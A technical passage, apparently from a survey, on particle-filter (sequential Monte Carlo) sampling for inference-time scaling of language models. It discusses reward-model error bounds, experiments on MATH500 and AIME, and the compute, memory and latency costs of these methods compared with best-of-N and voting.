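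The limit assumes that the algorithm has no other information about the target. If the target is one of K known distributions, about T × √(log K) evaluations are enough. For a million candidates, √(log K) is about 3.7. The algorithm samples from the average of the candidates, and whenever the scores show that a fragment is much more likely than this average predicts, it can discard at least half the candidates. Golowich and colleagues offer this as a simplified model of test-time training, in which a system updates a model's weights while working on a problem. Their algorithm has to go through every candidate, so it is not yet practical.

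### How accurate must the reward model be?

The guarantees above depend on how close each score is to the true value, which is hard to measure. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, instead compare each score with the scores one step later. A perfect score equals the average score over the base model's possible next steps. The Bellman error ε measures the largest deviation from this rule, so every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of that average.

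If we know only this about the scores, any sampler needs at least on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) operations in the worst case. With ε = 0.1, that is about 600 for 100 steps and 190 million for 300. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, this bound no longer grows exponentially. With ε = 1/T, it never exceeds 2, and the number of operations SMC needs grows only as T². To avoid exponential growth, a reward model for solutions twice as long must therefore be about twice as consistent from one step to the next.

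"Polynomial" can still mean expensive. The number of particles that Zhu and Lu prove sufficient for an error of δ is

N = L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ),

where L is the largest factor by which a score can rise or fall in one step. With L = 2, T = 20 and δ = 0.1, perfectly consistent scores require 6,400 particles, but an ε of only 0.05 requires 1.7 million. The limit on L also excludes a score of zero for a wrong answer, since no finite factor leads from a positive score to zero. The result therefore suits graded rewards better than a check that is simply right or wrong.

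A small Bellman error is also not always necessary. Suppose a scorer doubles every true value at even steps and halves it at odd steps. Its scores violate the rule by a factor of 4, but the sampler behaves as it would with perfect scores because resampling only compares fragments of equal length. The exponential lower bound comes from cases where small inconsistencies build up in the same direction. Rohatgi's condition excludes this buildup by requiring every score to stay within a constant factor of the true value. Under that condition, a polynomial amount of computation can suffice even if ε does not shrink.

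For step-by-step sampling with one particle, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2Tε, where T is the number of steps. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on a 20-step answer therefore requires an ε of at most 0.0025. Zhu and Lu reduce this error by generating several complete answers in turn and using a Metropolis–Hastings test to decide whether each new answer replaces the current one. In their bounds, cutting the error from 10 to 0.1 per cent multiplies the computation needed by 100 for SMC but only by about 3 for their method. However, the computation their method needs grows as T³ instead of T².

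### Switching prompts

Testing the theory requires a problem whose target distribution is known. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* creates one by giving the same model, Qwen3-0.6B, two different prompts. One prompt defines the starting distribution over outputs, and the other defines the target. The perfect score for a fragment is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the starting prompt. Both probabilities are easy to compute, and one can sample the target directly for comparison.

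In the first experiment, the two prompts were identical, for instance a request for a scene about a dragon negotiating peace, so only the scores could cause errors. The experimenters distorted the scores towards a third prompt, such as the same scene written as a news article, and gradually reduced the distortion to zero by the last of 64 tokens. For each of 50 distortions, they ran SMC 200 times with 32 particles. They measured error as the difference between the average log-probabilities of SMC's outputs and those of true samples. The error increased with the divergence between the true and distorted intermediate targets, with a correlation of 0.81.

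The second experiment used perfect scores and varied the target prompt. The error again rose with the distance between the target and the base model. In a third experiment, which used 2 to 128 particles, SMC sampled more accurately than importance sampling and best-of-N, and it improved as the number of particles grew.

These tests support the theory's ranking of easy and hard problems, but not its numerical predictions. The experiments used KL divergences in place of both constants because C_act was too large to compute and the chi-square estimates were too noisy. The chi-square values were far larger than the number of particles, so the bound guaranteed nothing in the cases where SMC worked. The error measure is also lenient, because two different distributions can have the same average log-probabilities.

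### Sampling faithfully or finding one answer

The same theory predicts much less about mathematics. The experiments compared SMC with best-of-N on each problem in MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME sets, running each method 100 times per problem with a small Qwen2.5 model, a seven-billion-parameter PRM and N = 32. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and on most AIME problems, so its advantage did not come from a few lucky cases. Tran and colleagues may have found no consistent advantage because they used stronger base models.

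The experimenters then made the PRM's scores more or less extreme on ten MATH500 problems. They estimated the chi-square divergence and measured how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct. Accuracy was often higher when the divergence was larger, the opposite of what the bound suggests.

The running example shows how this can happen. The table gives the result of resampling the openings by different scores, with a very large number of particles and no check of the final answer.

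| Score used for resampling | Particles that begin with B | Correct solutions | Chi-square divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| √V | 25% | 30% | 0.3 |
| V | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| V² | 90% | 82% | 1.8 |
| V³ | 99% | 89% | 19.8 |
| V with A and B swapped | 1% | 11% | 19.8 |

Perfect scores reproduce the target's openings exactly but lead to a correct answer only half the time. Sharper scores undersample the correct solutions that begin with A, which raises the divergence, but they also remove many more wrong ones. The last two rows have the same divergence but opposite results because the chi-square divergence measures how far the particles are from the target, not whether they have moved towards promising fragments or away from them. Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on how well the PRM ranks the fragments.

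The number of candidates needed also depends on the goal. With T = 2, C_act = 10 and perfect scores, the bound requires 4,000 particles for a total variation error of 0.1. Yet 16 independent answers from the base model, each correct with probability 0.18, include at least one correct answer 96 per cent of the time. Someone who can reliably check answers could stop there, but a safety tester could not, because a sampler that returns only one of two equally common kinds of harm has a total variation error of 0.5, however many examples it finds.

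Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm designed to sample earns more reward than one designed to maximise it, even with perfect scores. For mathematics, a more useful theory would establish how many particles are needed to reach some part of the target, rather than to reproduce all of it. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* leaves that as an open problem.

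## What does the extra computation buy?

Puri and colleagues solved 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 with 32 particles and a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from 2025, solves about 17 of them with a single answer, according to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*. Particle methods improved the older models, but they took more computation than you would expect from the number of particles, and best-of-N often achieved as much with fewer tokens.

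### What to count

Papers measure resource use in particles, generated tokens, arithmetic, memory or waiting time, and a method can use little by one measure and a lot by another. Generating N particles of T tokens each takes N × T tokens. The amount of arithmetic also depends on the size of the generator and of any reward model, and the waiting time depends on how many answers the hardware can extend at once.

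A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. One reading can serve many answers, so extending 64 answers together takes far less than 64 times as long as extending one. *Power-SMC* describes this with a factor s(N), the gain in tokens per second from handling N answers together. The waiting time is proportional to T × N/s(N). With 64 particles, Power-SMC took about 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, which implies that s(64) is about 40. The implied value for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is about 20.

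Metropolis–Hastings can take much longer than SMC for nearly the same amount of computation, because its revisions have to run one after another and SMC's particles advance in parallel. Suppose an answer has 16 blocks, and Metropolis–Hastings makes ten revisions after each block, each starting from a random position. It then generates about 43.5 times as many tokens as a single answer. An SMC run with 48 particles generates 48 times as many.

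That advantage depends on the GPU being otherwise idle. A busy service already groups requests from many users, so 64 particles take up as much room as 64 requests. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* gives estimates for Qwen3-4B on one H100 GPU that look like the busy case. The time grows in proportion to the number of independent answers, from 33 seconds for 16 to 67 for 32 and 268 for 128.

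### The reward model's share

Puri and colleagues' budget of 32 generations excludes the computation used to score the solutions. Two of their generators had 1.5 billion parameters, and their PRM had seven billion. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with these generators each token of a solution takes about 3 billion operations to generate and 14 billion to score. The PRM therefore accounts for about 82 per cent of the arithmetic, even if it processes each token only once.

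The PRM may read each step more than once. If a solution has ten steps of equal length and the PRM rereads everything from the start after each one, it reads 55 steps instead of ten. The last column of the table compares 32 solutions with one unscored answer of the same length.

| Method | Operations per token | Arithmetic for 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no PRM | 3 billion | 32 times |
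| PRM reads each token once | 17 billion | 181 times |
| PRM rereads after each of ten steps | 80 billion | 853 times |

With the same amount of computation as the second row, majority voting could use 181 answers instead of 32. Best-of-N also needs the PRM, but only at the end, so the PRM never has to process the same text twice.

The extra computation could instead go to a larger generator. In the results Puri and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on its own scored 82.0 per cent on MATH500 and solved nine AIME problems, while the particle filter with the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 84.6 per cent and solved seven. If the solutions are equally long, the filter takes almost four times as much arithmetic as the large model. However, at two bytes per parameter, its weights need about 17 gigabytes of memory instead of 144, so it can run on a single GPU that could not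 hold the large model.

The PRM usually accounts for a smaller share of the running time than of the computation, because it can process a whole step at once, while the generator must generate one token at a time. Tran and colleagues ran the generator and the PRM on separate A100 GPUs. Their token counts include only the generator's output, so they omit the PRM's computation on the second GPU.

### When a trained score repays its cost

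A twist or value function also has to be trained. For example, a value network as large as the generator might be trained on 10,000 problems with 80 solutions each, the larger of the two numbers that Feng and colleagues used. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading or writing it, so writing the 800,000 solutions and training on them once takes about as much arithmetic as writing 3.2 million solutions.

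Suppose SMC with 60 solutions then matches a plain vote over 240. Writing and scoring 60 solutions takes as much arithmetic as writing 120, so each question saves the arithmetic of writing 120 solutions. After about 27,000 questions, the total savings equal the computation used for training. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a researcher who tests 500 problems would not.

The calculation must be redone for each new generator, since a value network works best for the model whose solutions it was trained on. A ready-made PRM is trained once and used with many generators, which is a good reason to choose one even when it fits a particular generator less well. A safety tester who trains a twist for a single prompt uses it only there, and should count the outputs used in training as part of the computation for that one measurement.

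### Why particles wait for each other

Resampling compares all the particles, so none can continue until every particle has finished its step. Suppose one particle writes steps of 20 and then 80 tokens, while another writes steps of 80 and then 20. If neither waits, both finish in the time it takes to write 100 tokens. If they have to wait for each other after the first step, it takes the time of 160 tokens for both to finish.

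Fixed-length blocks avoid this problem but don't remove the rest of the delay. The particle filter in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* uses blocks of 128 tokens and weights particles by the generator's confidence, without a reward model. With 16 particles, it generates about as many tokens as 16 independent answers, roughly 100,000, but takes 68 seconds, compared with 33 for the independent answers.

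About 60 per cent of the extra time comes from generating text in short bursts, which the serving software is not designed to do. Another 30 per cent comes from stopping and restarting at each of about 64 rounds, and 10 per cent from copying the particles' stored state. A related method in the same paper also runs a guide model over every block, which raises the total to 85 seconds. A PRM would add a similar kind of delay.

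Running 16 particles therefore takes as long as generating 32 independent answers. Puri and colleagues, however, say that their filter takes about as long as N independent answers if the software reuses the computation for shared beginnings. Tran and colleagues found independent sampling to be the slowest method, which they attribute to generating the answers one at a time. Their result is little evidence of how long best-of-N would take on a system that generates its answers in parallel.

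### Copying a particle's memory

While a model writes, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache is specific to one text. When resampling copies a particle, the system has to copy its cache, let both particles share it, or recompute it.

The cache can take up more memory than the model. A model with 28 layers that stores 1,024 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs 57 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 32 particles of 1,000 tokens need 1.8 gigabytes, and 32 particles of 12,000 tokens need 22 gigabytes. The loss of diversity that harms accuracy can also save memory. If all the long particles share their first 6,000 tokens and the system stores that part once, the total falls to about 11 gigabytes.

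*Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) adds that reading the cache takes up most of the generation time. This limits the benefit of running particles in parallel, because all particles share one read of the weights, but each has its own cache after any shared prefix.

Power-SMC rearranges the caches after resampling so that each copy has the right one, and it has a fallback for models whose software has no function for this. Tran and colleagues report an overhead of roughly 10 per cent of the running time for their backtracking methods, which recompute the caches of old fragments.

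### Using more particles only on hard problems

Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) reorder the cache and vary the number of particles with the difficulty of the problem. Their method, adaptive sequential Monte Carlo (ASMC), samples from distributions sharpened in the same way as the power distribution. With a budget of 128×, it solved 80.6 per cent of the problems in MATH500. The 95th-percentile time per problem was 73.7 seconds, compared with 1,318 seconds (22 minutes) for Metropolis–Hastings at the same budget.

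When an answer is three times as long, Metropolis–Hastings takes about nine times as long to revise it, but parallel particles take only about three times as long to write it. Wang and colleagues also found that ASMC kept improving beyond the budget at which best-of-N levelled off. Runs whose effective sample size had fallen very low were much more likely to fail, while the choice of resampling scheme made little difference.

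Adapting the number of particles to each problem can save a lot of computation. If four particles are enough for 80 per cent of problems and the rest need 64, the average is 16. But the system must first recognise the hard problems. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* tested one method, which draws a set of independent answers and measures how uncertain the model is near the end of each. On two mathematics competitions from 2026, more than 90 per cent of the problems this method selected for extra computation were hard. Generating the initial answers also takes computation, and on easy problems it may account for most of the total.

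### Comparisons at equal tokens

Tran and colleagues counted generated tokens for three small models. The table compares each method with best-of-N over 32 answers, averaged over four benchmarks. Each cell gives the difference in tokens, then the difference in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-4-mini-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 32 | +51% / 0.0 | +42% / −0.5 | +37% / +1.6 |
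| SMC, 32 particles | +46% / −0.1 | +22% / −0.7 | +55% / +0.9 |
| Power Backtrack SMC, 8 | −23% / +1.8 | −31% / +1.1 | −32% / +3.5 |
| Subpool Selection, 8 | −38% / +2.5 | −34% / +2.0 | −48% / +2.6 |

With the same number of candidates, ordinary SMC generated 22 to 55 per cent more tokens than best-of-N and was about as accurate. Comparing them at equal numbers of candidates therefore makes ordinary SMC look more efficient than it is. The two methods that can return to earlier fragments used fewer tokens and were more accurate with all three models, although these results come from the researchers who invented both methods.

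Resampling looks better on problems that the model rarely solves. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* compared 16 particles with 16 independent answers on the hardest quarter of three AIME sets, over ten runs. The particle filter raised the average share of correct answers from 17.0 to 22.8 per cent on the 2024 set, from 4.9 to 8.3 on the 2025 set and from 5.6 to 14.7 on the 2026 set. Majority voting improved by 7.1 points on the 2024 set and 14.3 on the 2026 set, but did not improve on the 2025 set.

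A quarter of an AIME set is seven or eight problems, so these averages depend heavily on one or two of them. The comparison also equalizes token counts, not running time. In the time the filter needs, the model could generate 32 independent answers for a vote. The average share of correct answers would stay the same, but the vote could become more reliable.

### Where more answers stop helping

Sampling more answers can reduce accuracy. Suppose that 18 per cent of the answers to a problem are correct, and 2 per cent are wrong answers that the PRM scores above every correct one. Best-of-N succeeds only if its N answers include a correct one and none of these high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.98^N − 0.80^N.

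| Answers | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This PRM | 18% | 51% | 68% | 70% | 52% | 27% |
| Perfect scorer | 18% | 55% | 80% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A benchmark's overall accuracy curve can look flat because, with more computation, accuracy is still rising on some problems but has begun to fall on others. Resampling with the same PRM could make accuracy start to fall at a smaller amount of computation, since it copies the partial solutions that lead to answers the PRM overrates.

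Real selection rules do much worse than perfect selection. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* reports the percentage of problems solved when different rules choose among 32 answers from Qwen3-4B, shown in the next table. The scorer is the same seven-billion-parameter PRM that Puri and colleagues used.

| Choice among 32 answers | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Science questions (GPQA) | Programming |
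|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 45.3 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 18.9 |
| Highest PRM score | 51.7 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 14.8 |
| Majority vote | 60.8 | 65.8 | 43.4 | 19.0 |
| Vote weighted by PRM score | 60.8 | 68.3 | 47.9 | 18.5 |
| Perfect choice | 75.8 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 35.0 |

On both AIME sets, unweighted voting was more accurate than selecting the answer with the highest PRM score, and it didn't require a second model. On programming problems, the mathematical PRM selected answers less accurately than random choice. On one AIME 2024 problem, only one of 32 answers was correct (902), while eleven gave 2. Voting, reward models and measures of the model's own confidence all failed to select the correct answer, and doubling the number of answers would probably not have helped.

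A different limit applies even when the reward is perfect. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a mixture of the kinds of writer in its training data, and proves that drawing independent answers is then not the best use of a budget. If a tenth of the writers solve a problem 50 per cent of the time and the rest solve it 1 per cent of the time, an independent answer is correct 5.9 per cent of the time.

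Their method puts high-reward answers back into the prompt so that the model continues in the same manner. If the better writers produce such answers nine times as often as the others, putting one in the prompt raises the better writers' share from 10 to 50 per cent, and the next answer is correct 25.5 per cent of the time. More examples bring this closer to 50 per cent, the better writers' rate, but no prompt can raise it further. In experiments where every method had the same scorers and token budgets, this approach was consistently more efficient than the usual ones. The proof covers only methods that draw complete answers, so it doesn't show how SMC compares.

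### One long chain instead

A model can also use extra tokens to reason for longer in a single answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes about 1,000 tokens per AIME problem. In tests by Tran and colleagues, SMC with this model solved 18.7 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, using 41,000 tokens per problem. Even a perfect choice among 32 independent answers would have solved only 31.3 per cent. Qwen3-4B solves 56.5 per cent with one answer, and its answers to mathematical problems average about 6,000 tokens. It also solves 50.0 per cent of AIME 2026, which took place after its release, so memorised problems are unlikely to explain the difference. The difference comes from better training, which uses computation that test-time budgets don't count.

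MATH500 leaves hardly any room for improvement. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported a score of 97.3 per cent for single answers from its reasoning model R1. The gains in the particle experiments, a few points between 80 and 88 per cent, are therefore evidence about the sampling methods but not about what the best models can do.

A fairer test compares both uses of the budget in one model. In experiments by Giannone and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B solved 35.5 per cent of AIME 2025 with one long chain of at most 32,000 tokens. With reasoning switched off, the same model solved 38.9 per cent, about one more problem, using their entropic particle filter with at most 12,000 tokens per particle. If the filter used 32 particles, the most in their main tests, it could generate up to 384,000 tokens, 12 times the single chain's limit. Including the PRM, it could use up to about 60 times as much arithmetic.

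The particle filter does have an advantage in speed. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 32,000 tokens takes more than five minutes, while 12,000 tokens take two minutes, plus the delays from resampling and scoring. Someone with idle GPUs and little time could reasonably prefer the filter.

According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), reasoning models tend to become less accurate when they revise their own work too many times in a long chain, possibly because the revisions contradict or repeat one another. Beyond that point, it may be better to use the budget for several chains than for one longer chain. In the comparison by Giannone and colleagues, best-of-N over long chains reached 41.1 per cent. A model of the same size with further training, e3-1.7B, reached 43.8 per cent without best-of-N.
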